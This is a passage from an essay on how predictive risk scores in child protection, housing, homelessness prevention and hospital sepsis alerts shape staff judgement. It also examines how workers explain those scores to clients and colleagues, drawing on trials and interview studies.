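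Staff may respond more to a rule attached to a score than to the score itself. Before the tool existed, Allegheny screeners investigated 58% of the referrals that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Once it was in use, they investigated 71% of those that qualified. The requirement to get a supervisor's approval probably explains part of the rise. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals on either side of the points where the display in the county they studied changed colour. Teams took up more referrals, and sent more to formal investigation, just past the point where orange ("high") turned red ("very high"). This is weak evidence, because the other boundaries had no such effect and one seemed to have the reverse.

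If rules and labels do influence staff more than the number does, Allegheny's current display removes the wrong element. For the highest-risk referrals, it keeps the label and the default decision but drops the number, which staff seem able to resist.

### Whether a score narrows what staff look at

Seeing a score could lead staff to gather worse evidence, even if they rarely copy it. An investigator might stop asking questions once the score seemed to settle the matter, or ask only questions that would confirm it. This is the least tested step in the argument, because none of these researchers went into a home with investigators and recorded what they looked for.

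The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial in *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score after hearing the new allegation. For the others, the screen showed no score. The teams didn't have to use the tool, but their notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

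Teams investigated about 30% of referrals whether or not they had the score, and having it did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Instead, teams with the score seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found an injury on 6% of the children sent to them by teams without the score, and on about 11% of those sent by teams with it. The investigators did not see the scores, so a high score can't have prompted them to look for bruises.

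The researchers think the score freed the teams to concentrate on what it left out. It summed up the family's history with the agency in one number, so workers could ask how the new allegation fitted that history and what had changed. The notes offer some support for this. When the score was available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" and "prior".

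Word counts are a rough guide to what people were thinking, though. The list of time words included "history", "past" and "previous", and the model's predictions were based mainly on history. Some of the increase could therefore come from workers focusing on the same facts the model used. The rise in discovered injuries is better evidence that the teams were learning something beyond the score.

In the Douglas County transcripts, workers examined the score closely only when they disagreed with it. They explained their disagreement by saying that it gave too much weight to old records or to a parent's drinking, or that it didn't account for the family's present circumstances. Some of these explanations were mistaken. Several workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model didn't use criminal records. When the score matched the team's decision, nobody in the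 transcripts questioned it, and one worker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good".

If staff challenge a score only when it contradicts them, it can't mislead them much, but it can make them overconfident. A team that has overlooked something and then sees a low score has one more reason to move on to the next family. This reduces scrutiny, but not in the way that people who argue for hiding scores expect, because the workers had already reached their decision independently.

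An agency can have staff record a provisional view before they see the score, then explain any later change to that view. This keeps the first view independent while still letting staff use the score. So even if scores do contaminate evidence, the agency doesn't necessarily have to hide them permanently.

### Whether hiding the score does better

The Colorado trial is the only one of these experiments to follow what happened to people afterwards, using statewide hospital records. Over the following months, children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, or about 0.03 fewer per child from an average of 0.17. The result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

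The main result in *Better Together?* is a fall of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) in a combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergencies. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this measure than other children. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the formula for combining them. The trial found no clear effect on how many children were reported again or removed from home.

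These results are encouraging but not conclusive. But hiding the score is justified only if the harm from distorted judgement exceeds the benefit of the information, and the best estimate here is that showing the score prevented harm. Almost all of the gain came from difficult cases, such as those where the team's notes contained words like "unclear" or "unknown". These are also the cases where one might expect uncertain staff to defer to the score.

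The teams did better with high-scoring children too. Without the score, children who would have scored 20 but whom the team decided not to investigate went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. With the score, the figure was about 0.1. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had ignored its staff and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the model, the children would have been no better off than with teams that could see the score and overrule it.

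Hiding a score also leaves staff with whatever biases they already had. In the Colorado trial, when the score was unavailable, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face investigation than other children with similar scores. That gap disappeared when teams could see the score. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the trial included only 170 Black children and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. But the figures suggest that a visible score can sometimes reduce bias.

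A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan built the tool used in the Colorado trial, and the trial is part of a research programme that she helps to lead. She also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon meetings. Eiermann and colleagues, who did not help develop the tool they studied, report a much smaller effect. The two findings are compatible, because the teams they studied used the tool when it was new and looked at the score only after deciding. An agency that wants to rely on the reduction in injuries should still look for a second trial by people with no stake in the tool.

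A more selective policy is to show the score only when it is likely to be right. Jabbour and her co-authors tested this with the other half of their clinicians, who saw a message that the model was deferring to them when it was likely to be wrong about a condition. The table's two error rates are the share of conditions not needing treatment that clinicians treated and the share of conditions needing treatment that they left untreated.

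| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model was deferring | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed as many patients who needed treatment as when they saw those predictions. Overall accuracy recovered only partly, although the remaining gap from 62% could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure.

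When the model gave no prediction, the clinicians seem to have taken this as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each of them had ticked a box to confirm that the message did not mean this. Missed treatment rose by about 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, and by about two points among those who had. The researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, so this is only a hint that experience helps.

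The test also favoured selective withholding, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A system in actual use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would hide more correct ones and show more wrong ones.

The same thing could happen with flags. If the invented county told its outreach workers that the model scores every family, they might treat a family without a flag as safe, even though half of the families heading for placement have no flag. That would be an omission error. An agency can prevent it by not telling staff about the model, as New York does, but then those staff can't warn anyone when the model goes wrong.

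### The missing experiment

Most of these experiments compared people who saw a score with people who had none. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score discussed the same stream of reports as teams with it, and the score did not affect which families came before them. Caseworkers in New York and reviewers at DWP, however, handle cases that a model has already helped to choose. None of the experiments tested whether staff do better when they can see the score that helped select the case, which is the practical question for their employers.

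In the child protection studies, the people who saw the scores were deciding which reports to investigate. None of the researchers showed a score to the investigators who visit the home afterwards. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that seeing a score would bias investigators, but it doesn't refute it. The clinicians are in some ways a closer comparison, because they were deciding what to do about a patient already in front of them, and they did rely on bad predictions.

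An agency that reviews open cases could run the missing experiment. The model would select cases as usual, and the agency would add some chosen at random. It would then randomly assign teams to see no sign of how it had chosen the cases, a flag on those the model had selected, or a score for every case. Assigning whole teams is safer than assigning individual cases, because a worker who saw scores for some families could learn to guess them for others.

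The researchers would need to measure the evidence workers gathered as well as their decisions. They could record whom each worker interviewed and whether the file included facts that counted against the flag. Reviewers who knew neither the score nor the team's group could judge whether the decision was sound. Hospital records would show what happened later, as they did in Colorado. Among the teams that saw scores, the agency could also randomly show scores from one of two equally accurate models, as in the admissions experiment. This would measure how much workers relied on the scores without giving anyone a score known to be worse.

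The study would be large but possible. If reviewers judged 30% of decisions unsound in one group and 25% in another, the agency would need about 1,250 cases in each of the three groups, or 3,750 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. New York's agency could reach that total in about 15 months at its present rate of review. In practice it would need more cases, and so more time, because cases handled by the same team tend to resemble each other. Its random cases would come from investigations already under way, so no family would face a first visit just for the research.

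DWP could start sooner because its blind reviews of advance payments already include random requests. It needs only to let a randomly chosen group of reviewers see the ratings. It should also ask both groups to write down why each claim needed checking, and compare their answers with the reasons the model selected it.

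## Giving reasons to clients

When the outreach worker in the invented county visits the mother, the mother may ask two similar-sounding questions. "Why me?" is about the selection decision, that is, why the county sent someone to her house and not the one next door. "Why this decision?" is about the case decision, such as why the worker is offering weekly visits instead of leaving a leaflet. The worker has just made the case decision herself, so she can give her reasons for it.

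A frontline worker who cannot see the risk score cannot properly answer a mother who asks "why me?". The worker would need to know which outcome the model predicts, which of the mother's records raised her rank, and why the county visits families ranked 19 but not those ranked 18.

The two questions sometimes overlap. If a manager tells the outreach worker to offer weekly visits to every "priority family", the flag becomes one of the reasons for the case decision, so she can't fully explain that decision either. In a housing queue, the ranking largely determines who gets the next flat. Someone who asks why another person got it is asking both questions, and a worker who can't explain the ranking can tell them very little.

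### What the worker can say

The outreach worker could admit that she doesn't know. "Your name was on a list of priority families, and nobody told me why" is true, and the mother can at least see that the worker isn't keeping anything back. But it gives the mother nothing to check, so she won't discover from this conversation if the county has confused her records with another woman's. She may also guess at a reason, perhaps that a neighbour has complained about her. The worker could prevent that without seeing a score if the county had told her how well its list performs, because she could then add that three out of four families on it are not heading for the outcome the county is worried about.

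"The computer picked you" is only partly true. It suggests that the computer found something wrong with this family, when 42 of the 50 families ranked 19 are not heading for a foster care placement. It also leaves out the managers, who set the threshold at 19 because they could afford 100 visits. With money for only 50, they would have set it at 20, and nobody would have visited this mother, although her records and score would have been the same. The county's budget is as much a cause of the visit as anything in her file. Blaming the computer draws her attention away from the budget and the people who set it, both of which she could question.

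The worker might instead point to what she learned during the visit. There is no cot, and the mother says she is behind on the rent. These are good reasons for offering a cot and help with the rent, and the mother can dispute them if they are wrong. They can't explain the visit, because the worker learned them after she arrived. If a fifth of the 900 families without a flag have similar needs, she would have found much the same thing in 180 other homes. If she answers "why me?" by mentioning the missing cot, she explains why she is offering help but not why the county chose this family, and the mother may not notice the difference. A supervisor who later reads the case notes may not notice either, and may take good reasons for the help as proof that the county chose the right family.

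Finally, the worker could offer a plausible reason that was not the real one. She might read the file and guess, "We came because you stayed in a shelter." The guess could even be reasonable. Suppose that 40 of the 100 flagged families have a shelter stay on record, as do 60 of the other 900. A family with a shelter stay then has a 40% chance of a visit, against about 7% for a family without one. But 60 families with a shelter stay got no visit, so the stay can't be the whole reason, and the worker can't know how much it counted in this case. The mother may now spend time disputing the shelter record when the old hotline call mattered more. She may also avoid the shelter the next time she needs it.

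Giving a client a false reason is worse than saying "I don't know" because it ends the questioning. An honest worker can also give a false reason, since somebody who works from a list for months will form a theory about it and may come to state that theory as fact. A deliberate cover story, such as "we visit all new mothers", does even more damage because a client can discover the lie by talking to one neighbour.

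The worker can combine the honest parts of these replies by saying that a computer model ranked families using county records, that she doesn't know what put this family near the top, and that she is offering a cot because of what she has just seen. It's a decent answer, but a mother who wants to know which record to correct still has to find someone else to ask.

### Workers who could see the score

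Showing workers the score would not necessarily help them give clients reasons. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines a tool that an American county used to decide who should get scarce housing first. A county worker asked a homeless applicant a few questions to confirm eligibility, then pressed a button. The software collected the applicant's records from the county's databases and predicted how likely each of three events was in the next 12 months if the applicant stayed homeless: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, and repeated emergency room visits. It turned these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and the worker placed the applicant on the waiting lists that matched the score.

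The tool had replaced a questionnaire with some intrusive questions, including whether the applicant had exchanged sex for money. The county thought these questions could retraumatise people and that the answers were unreliable. But applicants knew what the county had asked them. One service provider recalled that yearly conversations about which questions to add had stopped when the new tool arrived.

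Kuo and colleagues recruited 21 people: four county workers who ran the tool, five people from non-profit service providers, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The researchers wanted detailed opinions on the system from people who knew nothing about machine learning, some of whom might have trouble reading. So they drew a comic strip for each of eight parts of the system's design, from the problem the county set out to solve to the way it gathered feedback. The first panels showed a choice the designers had faced. The next panel was blank, and the participant said what they would do. The researchers then shared some other participants' answers and revealed a last panel showing what the county had done. Each participant worked through the strips alone with a researcher, in sessions that averaged 108 minutes.

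The county workers saw scores every day but did not know how the tool calculated them. According to one worker, their supervisor said the model's developers had told him "don't ask what's in the sausage". The same worker had to tell people when their score qualified them for nothing, and said of those conversations that "we're both helpless in that situation". Unlike the invented outreach worker, this worker could tell a client the score, but couldn't say why it was low.

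Workers who disagreed with a score had two options. They could run an alternative assessment based on the old questionnaire, but the same worker said "we're really not supposed to do that". They could also file a request to prioritise someone, which took a lot of individual effort. The worker had done this for a man with a score of 3 who had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and had spent two years in abandoned houses.

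Clients could have confirmed or corrected some of the workers' doubts about the tool. Another county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops after moving into a tent. A model that counts visits could score this as an improvement, but the worker thought the person's health was probably worse. One formerly homeless participant had gone to hospital in pain and left after staff searched him for the third time. If a worker could tell such a person, "Your score is low partly because you haven't been to hospital lately", he would have a reason to explain why he had stopped going, which he might not otherwise think to mention.

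By the end of the session, the worker who had described feeling helpless said they could now be "more upfront with people" when giving them a score. A participant with health problems had learned that the tool relied on the county's records and planned to send the county updated medical documents. The comic strips had not explained anyone's individual score, but a general account of how the system worked was enough to help the worker talk to people about their scores and the applicant decide what to do.

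This is thin evidence, though, because it is one worker's statement about what they might do, and nobody checked whether their conversations with clients changed. All four county workers also came from the same street outreach unit, whose supervisor passed on the researchers' invitation.

### The housing tool today

Kuo and colleagues gave the tool a pseudonym, but their description matches the Allegheny Housing Assessment. Allegheny County, which also runs the child protection hotline tool, launched the housing tool in August 2020 and still uses it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) reports that in 2019 about 800 places came free and more than 2,000 eligible households went through an assessment. Most people who ask about their score are therefore probably asking why they have not got a home.

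Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) explains that the county added a fourth outcome to the model in August 2025: another shelter stay or contact with street outreach within a year. This outcome now contributes half of the score, and the other three share the rest equally. The table compares everyone in the data with those who score 10, the highest risk. Its rates are for people who did not receive housing through the programme.

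| Within 12 months | Everyone | People scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 12% | 29% |
| Jail booking | 16% | 39% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 24% | 46% |
| Shelter stay or street outreach | 32% | 58% |

The previous version was almost useless for predicting who would stay homeless. Given one person who did and one who didn't, it ranked the person who did higher only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The new version does so 68% of the time. A worker who told a client in 2023 that a high score meant "you're likely to be homeless next year" would have been giving a plausible reason with almost no evidence to support it, though the same statement is now roughly right.

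The update also lowered women's share of the single people who get the top score of 10, from 30% to 23%, probably because men are more likely to be homeless again within a year (38%, against 26% for women). Some women may therefore have dropped down the queue although nothing in their lives had changed. If one of them asks why, the true answer is that the county decided to give weight to future homelessness. Her worker could not find that out by studying her history.

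The department's FAQ, revised in January 2026, says that staff can always take a case to a conference with colleagues if the score doesn't fit what the person has told them. The department reserves the alternative questionnaire for people with too little history in the county's records, which it estimates at about 5% of cases. Clients cannot opt out of the tool. Staff may not feel free to call a case conference, since the workers whom Kuo and colleagues met also had ways to override a score and felt discouraged from using them.

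The score goes to the staff who run the housing queue, and to service providers when the county refers a client to them. The county doesn't tell clients where they stand, because the queue can change from day to day. The department held focus groups with homeless clients in early 2020 and learned that they wanted to better understand their position on the waiting list. Six years later, the department still says in its FAQ that it is "considering how to improve" the way it shares this information.

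### Cold calls in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model to find people who may soon lose their homes and offers them money and a case manager for several months. The Los Angeles Times' *Can L.A. stop homelessness before it starts?* reports that Jocelyn Escanuela got a call from a stranger at the unit, who said she had been selected for a $6,000 grant and a personal assistant to help her through her "crisis". Her family was fighting an eviction, and she wondered how the caller knew about any crisis. Neither Escanuela nor Dana Vanderford, who runs the unit, knows why she was selected, except that she had been using county services.

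Researchers at the California Policy Lab, part of the University of California, built the model. According to CalMatters' *Los Angeles County Is Testing AI's Ability To Prevent Homelessness*, the model uses 580 factors to rank about 90,000 people who have recently used the county's health or mental health services. When the researchers tested it, 24% of the 10,000 people at the top of the ranking became homeless within 18 months, compared with 7% of the whole group.

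The researchers work only with anonymised records. Smart Cities Dive reports that they send the county a ranked list without names, and that the county then looks up who the people are and how to reach them. The unit's staff therefore know who each person is but, if Vanderford's case is typical, not what drove the ranking. The researchers hold the data behind each rank but don't know whose it is. Separating the records from the names protects Escanuela's privacy, but an unintended effect is that nobody she talks to can answer her question.

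Even a full list of the factors would not have fully explained why the unit called Escanuela, because she was also picked at random from the high-risk list. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) explains that the unit offers help to some people chosen this way and never contacts a control group, so that researchers can find out whether the help works.

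Neither Blackwell and colleagues nor the press reports make clear whether the callers see a score or rank. LAist's *This LA County program can prevent homelessness* describes one of them, Emily Gonzales-Zentgraf, dialling from a spreadsheet. She could use a score in that spreadsheet to judge how worried to be, but not to answer someone who asked how the county had found them.

Gonzales-Zentgraf told the person who answered that she was calling from the county health department's "Housing Stabilization Team", and asked how they were doing. The callers avoid the word "homeless", which is in the unit's actual name, because they have found that it scares people. This seems a reasonable way to open a call, but someone who hears only "housing stabilization" does not learn that the county has predicted they may lose their home. If they ask why the county is calling and the caller still avoids the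 subject, the gentler name starts to hide the reason for the call.

Many recipients assume that the call is a scam. Sandricka Henderson told CalMatters that she waited for the caller to ask for her Social Security number. Armando Carrillo believed the offer after the county confirmed it by letter. Genice Brown, the caseworker who rang Henderson, offers to email people who are doubtful. Of the households that the unit tried to reach, 21% enrolled in the pilot period, from May 2022 to February 2023, and 35% enrolled in the following 19 months. In those 19 months the unit set up a dedicated outreach team. It also began ringing people once a week instead of every three days, because the old schedule was hard to keep up. Staff found that calling less often also made the offer look less like a scam.

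A good answer to "why me?" might reassure people, because a scammer would struggle to give one. But the caller can't be sure who has picked up the phone, and reading out someone's psychiatric admissions to prove that the offer is real would be a serious breach of privacy. The caller could instead say that the person recently used county services, that a computer model put them in a group in which about one in four people become homeless, and that the county then drew their name at random. This explanation leaves out the person's own risk factors, but it is true, and callers could give it whether or not they see scores.

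The people with the strongest reason to complain never get a call. By CalMatters' figures, about 6,300 of the 90,000 became homeless, and only about 2,400 of them were among the 10,000 ranked highest. The California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* reports that the model missed about 61% of the men and 62% of the women who became homeless. Members of the control group were on the list but will never find out. The county can't afford to help everyone, and the trial should show by 2027 whether the help prevents homelessness. Those are respectable reasons for leaving people out, but the county never has to give them to the people concerned.

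### What parents in New York sense

New York's Administration for Children's Services doesn't tell families or caseworkers when its model flags a case. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) draws on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents in New York, only two of whom knew that the agency used algorithms.

One of the others, whom Washington calls Kassy, had gone to the police three months after giving birth to report that her son's father had assaulted her. The officer reported the family to the child abuse hotline. ACS workers came to her flat late that night and told her to undress the baby so they could check him. The agency eventually deemed the case unfounded but still referred her to its preventive services. Kassy first heard about the algorithms from Washington, and their use fitted with how ACS had treated her: "they know how to make a human feel inhumane".

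*Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026), a conference abstract about 12 parents, reports that they described "feeling" the effects of algorithmic judgement in the services they had to attend, in how caseworkers treated them, and in decisions whose basis they could not see.

These accounts are strong evidence of how an investigation feels but weak evidence of what the models did. Even without a predictive model, police officers and caseworkers could have done everything Kassy describes. She had also learned about the algorithms from a researcher who sees them as a form of racialised surveillance, which may have influenced how she interpreted what happened in hindsight.

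Still, it's hard to see how the parents could have done better. A parent who blames an algorithm has the same evidence whether or not one was involved. This is a problem for ACS too. Even if no score had played any part in Kassy's case, her caseworker could not have reassured her that this was so, because the agency doesn't tell caseworkers either.

### Telling veterans about a flag

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tells its clinicians when a model flags one of their patients. Its suicide prevention programme, REACH VET, runs the model every month on the health records of veterans in its care. According to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the model uses 61 variables, including past suicide attempts and mental health diagnoses, to list the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest statistical risk. A clinician then reviews each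 listed veteran's care, talks to the veteran about having been identified, and offers extra help where it might be useful.

Staff who can see a risk flag don't necessarily tell clients about it. According to *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*, providers had contacted 98% of the 6,579 identified veterans by October 2020. At one large VA health care system, the model had identified 313 veterans. Clinicians recorded reaching out to 207 of them, but recorded telling only 22 (11% of the 207) that they were at high statistical risk. Some clinicians may have told patients without writing it down. Others may have thought that it would do harm, or not known how to put it.

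A VA official told Nextgov (*How VA Implements Predictive Analytics to Help Prevent Veteran Suicides*, 2019) that clinicians need to understand why the model has identified a veteran, but that this is very difficult with "a true machine-learning approach". REACH VET's model is simpler than that phrase suggests. It is a weighted formula, like the invented county's, so a clinician could at least be told which items counted most.

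The bigger difficulty is that the predicted outcome rarely happens. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* puts the model's positive predictive value for death by suicide at 0.05%, which means about one flagged veteran in 2,000 died by suicide in the period it examined. The model also missed 98% of the suicides. It did better at predicting suicide attempts and deaths together, but its accuracy was still low. A clinician who says "the computer thinks you may kill yourself" would badly mislead the patient. The clinician could truthfully say that the patient's records share features with those of people at higher risk, and that very few of the people the model flags die by suicide.

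Veterans seem able to cope with being told that a risk model has identified them. At one VA hospital, 102 psychiatric inpatients read the department's script for these conversations and two alternatives. One alternative explained that the result doesn't apply to most of the people the model identifies, and the other listed the patient's own risk factors and asked for their ideas. At least 69% of the patients rated each script as caring. When they imagined hearing their preferred script, 78% disagreed that they would feel hopeless afterwards, and seven patients agreed. The script listing the patient's own risk factors was the most popular, chosen by 42%, but its lead could be due to chance.

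The patients were reacting to a hypothetical call, and nearly half of those who received the questionnaire didn't return it. Seven people is enough to matter when the subject is suicide. The results suggest that fear of causing despair is a poor reason for never mentioning the model, though they don't show that clinicians should read a script to everyone.

### Whether clients want reasons

One could object that explaining scores to clients takes time away from helping them. A mother may want a cot, or to be left alone, and a worker who spends ten minutes explaining a formula has ten minutes less to help her. Much of the evidence supports this objection. Henderson told CalMatters that she "just really needed the help". Most of the advice VA inpatients gave clinicians was about listening and showing respect, and few patients mentioned the prediction. In Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI suicide prevention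 tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025), an American Legion official said the group's members would not be comfortable with removing human involvement from mental health care. Several participants in Kuo and colleagues' research thought the county should provide more housing instead of ranking people for it. Kassy thought ACS might not need its technology if it gave families the resources they lacked.

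An agency with a limited budget should take this seriously before it pays for elaborate explanations. But people such as Henderson were being offered something they could turn down. Reasons matter more to someone whom an agency has refused or is investigating, often because they can help that person get help. The participant who planned to send in new medical documents to improve her chances of housing knew what to send only because somebody had explained the tool to her. And if the hotline call in the invented mother's file was really about another woman, a kind worker who brings a free cot still leaves the error in her record, where it can raise her score again next year.

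Even people who care more about fair treatment than about reasons often need reasons to tell whether they were treated fairly. A woman who drops down Allegheny's housing queue can't tell from her new position whether the county has lost some of her records, treated women unfairly or changed its policy. A polite and sympathetic worker would make the news easier to hear, but the client still wouldn't know whether to complain.

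How much a worker needs to explain should therefore depend on what is at stake and whether the client can refuse. A short, general answer would be enough for a cold call offering money, but a parent under investigation needs facts specific enough to dispute. An agency also cannot conclude from its clients' silence that they don't care, because 11 of the 13 parents in Washington's 2025 essay had not known that there was an algorithm to ask about.

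## Giving reasons to colleagues

The outreach worker in the invented county decides that the mother should have weekly visits but can't arrange them alone. Her supervisor has to approve the hours, a community nurse has to agree to examine the baby, and a housing charity has to accept the family as a referral. If the worker leaves in the spring, her successor will start from whatever is in the file.

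These people need different reasons than the mother does. She wants to know whether the county has treated her fairly and has its facts right. The supervisor has 99 other flagged families and wants to know why this one should get the hours. The nurse wants to know what the worker saw that a nurse could help with, and how urgent it is. The charity has its own rules about whom it can help, so it needs facts that bear on them, such as the amount of unpaid rent. The successor wants to know what the worker found, when she found it and what she left unresolved, and may have nobody to ask if the file is unclear.

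Colleagues can often test a reason in ways that a client can't. A nurse can point out that a mark on a baby's back is a birthmark, and a worker can tell the nurse things that must be kept from the family, such as who made a report. Colleagues can therefore catch a mistake before it reaches the client, but only if they know what the case is based on. That depends on who can see the score. The supervisor may see it when the worker does not, the worker may see it when a colleague does not, or neither may see it.

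### When only the supervisor sees the score

The best argument for showing the score only to the supervisor is that she can combine it with the judgement of an investigator who hasn't been influenced by it. Suppose an investigator visits the county's 100 flagged families without knowing their ranks. As in the earlier example, she worries about 15 of the 25 families heading for a foster care placement and 12 of the other 75. If her judgement is equally good in both ranks, a supervisor who knows the ranks can work out what share of each group is heading for placement.

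| | Ranked 20 | Ranked 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator is worried | 66% | 42% |
| Investigator is not worried | 20% | 8% |

A family ranked 20 still has a one in five chance of a placement when the investigator sees nothing wrong. That is a good reason for a second visit, but the supervisor tells her only to go back, not why. She may take this as criticism of her work, or guess that someone has made a new complaint. She can defend what she saw in the house, but she can't challenge the supervisor's reason for doubting her conclusion. Because she doesn't know that a score is involved, she can't point out that it counts an old hotline call about another woman.

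The file will then show a visit that raised no concerns, followed by an instruction to visit again. Whoever takes over the case will probably assume that something in the first visit prompted the second. If the supervisor writes "further enquiries needed in view of family history", her note is close to the truth, but nobody reading it could tell that a formula had weighed that history, or how often the formula is wrong. New York's action meetings carry the same risk when the specialist knows about the flag and the caseworker doesn't.

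The supervisor can get the benefit in the table without keeping the score secret. Once the investigator has written down her own view, the supervisor can tell her the rank and the one-in-five figure. The reason for the second visit and the investigator's reply can then both go in the file.

### When a nurse has the score and the doctor does not

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a system that estimates every hour how likely each adult in the emergency department is to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The hospital gave the scores to the more junior colleagues, nurses on its rapid response team, who monitored them remotely on a tablet. Each patient had a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black for patients who already met the criteria.

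When a card turned red or black, the nurse phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) explains that the physicians did not see the app. They heard the risk category over the phone and decided whether to treat the patient, a decision the nurse had no authority to make.

The nurse had little to go on beyond the card's colour. The designers had replaced a continuous risk score with categories to make the screen easier to read, and the app gave no reasons for a patient's category. Quoting the score would have been misleading anyway. A card turned red when the model's score passed 60%, but only 20% of the alerts at that threshold were correct, whereas more than 60% would have been correct if the score were a true probability. About seven patients a day were flagged as high risk, so on an average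 day five or six of them would have been false alarms. A physician who replied that a patient with a red card didn't look septic would usually have been right, and the nurse couldn't tell which red cards were correct.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. Some physicians had asked the nurses why a patient was at high risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them. Dina Sarro, a nurse who worked on the project, describes the problem in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

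The nurses therefore looked for other reasons to give. Before phoning, they read the patient's notes, history and test results, a step the designers had not planned and one interviewee called "due diligence". One nurse would begin by saying that the patient had come up as high risk, mention the cough he had come in with and the tests the physician had already ordered, and ask whether the physician was thinking of sepsis. This was meant to show that it was not "a cold call". Nurses also grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes, and asked whether it was a good time to talk.

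The facts from the chart were true and the physician could check them, but the nurse had opened the chart and called because the card was red. Unlike an outreach worker who explains her visit by pointing to a missing cot, she said at the start that the system had flagged the patient, so the physician could tell the flag from the evidence. Sendak and colleagues concluded that a clinical decision needs a justification even if the model's output isn't explainable, and that getting from the output to a justification takes significant labour.

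### What the calls cost

Nurses did most of the work of getting risk scores across to doctors. The new system had disrupted the usual relations between the two groups, and the nurses had to manage the hierarchy as well as their own and the doctors' feelings. Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*, which presents research by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, calls this "repair work" and describes such work as often hidden and undervalued.

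The calls could also delay patients' care, because nurses sometimes waited for more information to reach the record before they felt confident enough to phone. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that before the launch, half of the patients who developed sepsis in the department met the criteria within about two hours of arriving. Even a short wait for better reasons could therefore use up much of the early warning the model was meant to provide.

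The hospital paid for some of the work of bringing together the two groups, which had previously had little to do with each other. In the four weeks before the launch, the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships and lines of communication. The whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting help from students and trainees. An agency that only gives its workers a list of flagged names may be leaving them to build these relationships in their own time.

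### Who could challenge the alert

At Duke, the nurses had the risk score, but the physicians, who did not have it, had more authority. Physicians could question an alert and reject it, and nurses generally deferred to them. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues, "I don't try to argue with them," and said that the physician knew the patient, while she was looking at a computer screen. Another said it would be hard to press for antibiotics because the emergency physicians didn't know who the nurses were.

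The physicians could sometimes spot a weakness in the model that the nurses couldn't. One said that whenever they ordered blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood, a call from Sepsis Watch came an hour later. This is only one doctor's impression, but it is plausible because the model's inputs included tests and drugs that clinicians order when they already suspect sepsis. Such an alert partly reflects the physician's own suspicion. The physician who ordered the test can discount it, but a colleague who has just taken over the patient might count the order and the alert as two separate warnings. If the nurse could have said, "His risk went up after someone ordered cultures", either doctor would have known how much weight to give the alert.

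The hospital could have given the nurses much better reasons for the black cards. A card turned black when the patient met explicit criteria, which clinicians had written and a separate program checked every five minutes. An app could list the criteria a patient had met. Yet one nurse told the interviewers that she lacked the information behind both the black and the red cards.

The physician's answer determined what went into the patient's record. If the physician agreed to treat the patient for sepsis, the nurse entered a standard note, partly so that the doctor who later admitted the patient could complete the treatment. Sendak and colleagues describe no such note for alerts that the physician dismissed. The app moved those patients to a list of people already screened, which at first allowed comments of up to 80 characters. A ward doctor treating the patient that night might therefore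 never learn about the alert or why a colleague had rejected it.

Two emergency departments run by the University of California San Diego record more of this information. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe a different model whose alerts go to nurses, who choose a response from a list. In about 55% of cases, the nurse chose to notify the doctor immediately. Other options included "No Infection Suspected". Nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without choosing anything. A reason picked from a menu gives little detail, but it shows a colleague that somebody considered the alert and what they decided.

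### Sepsis Watch since the pilot

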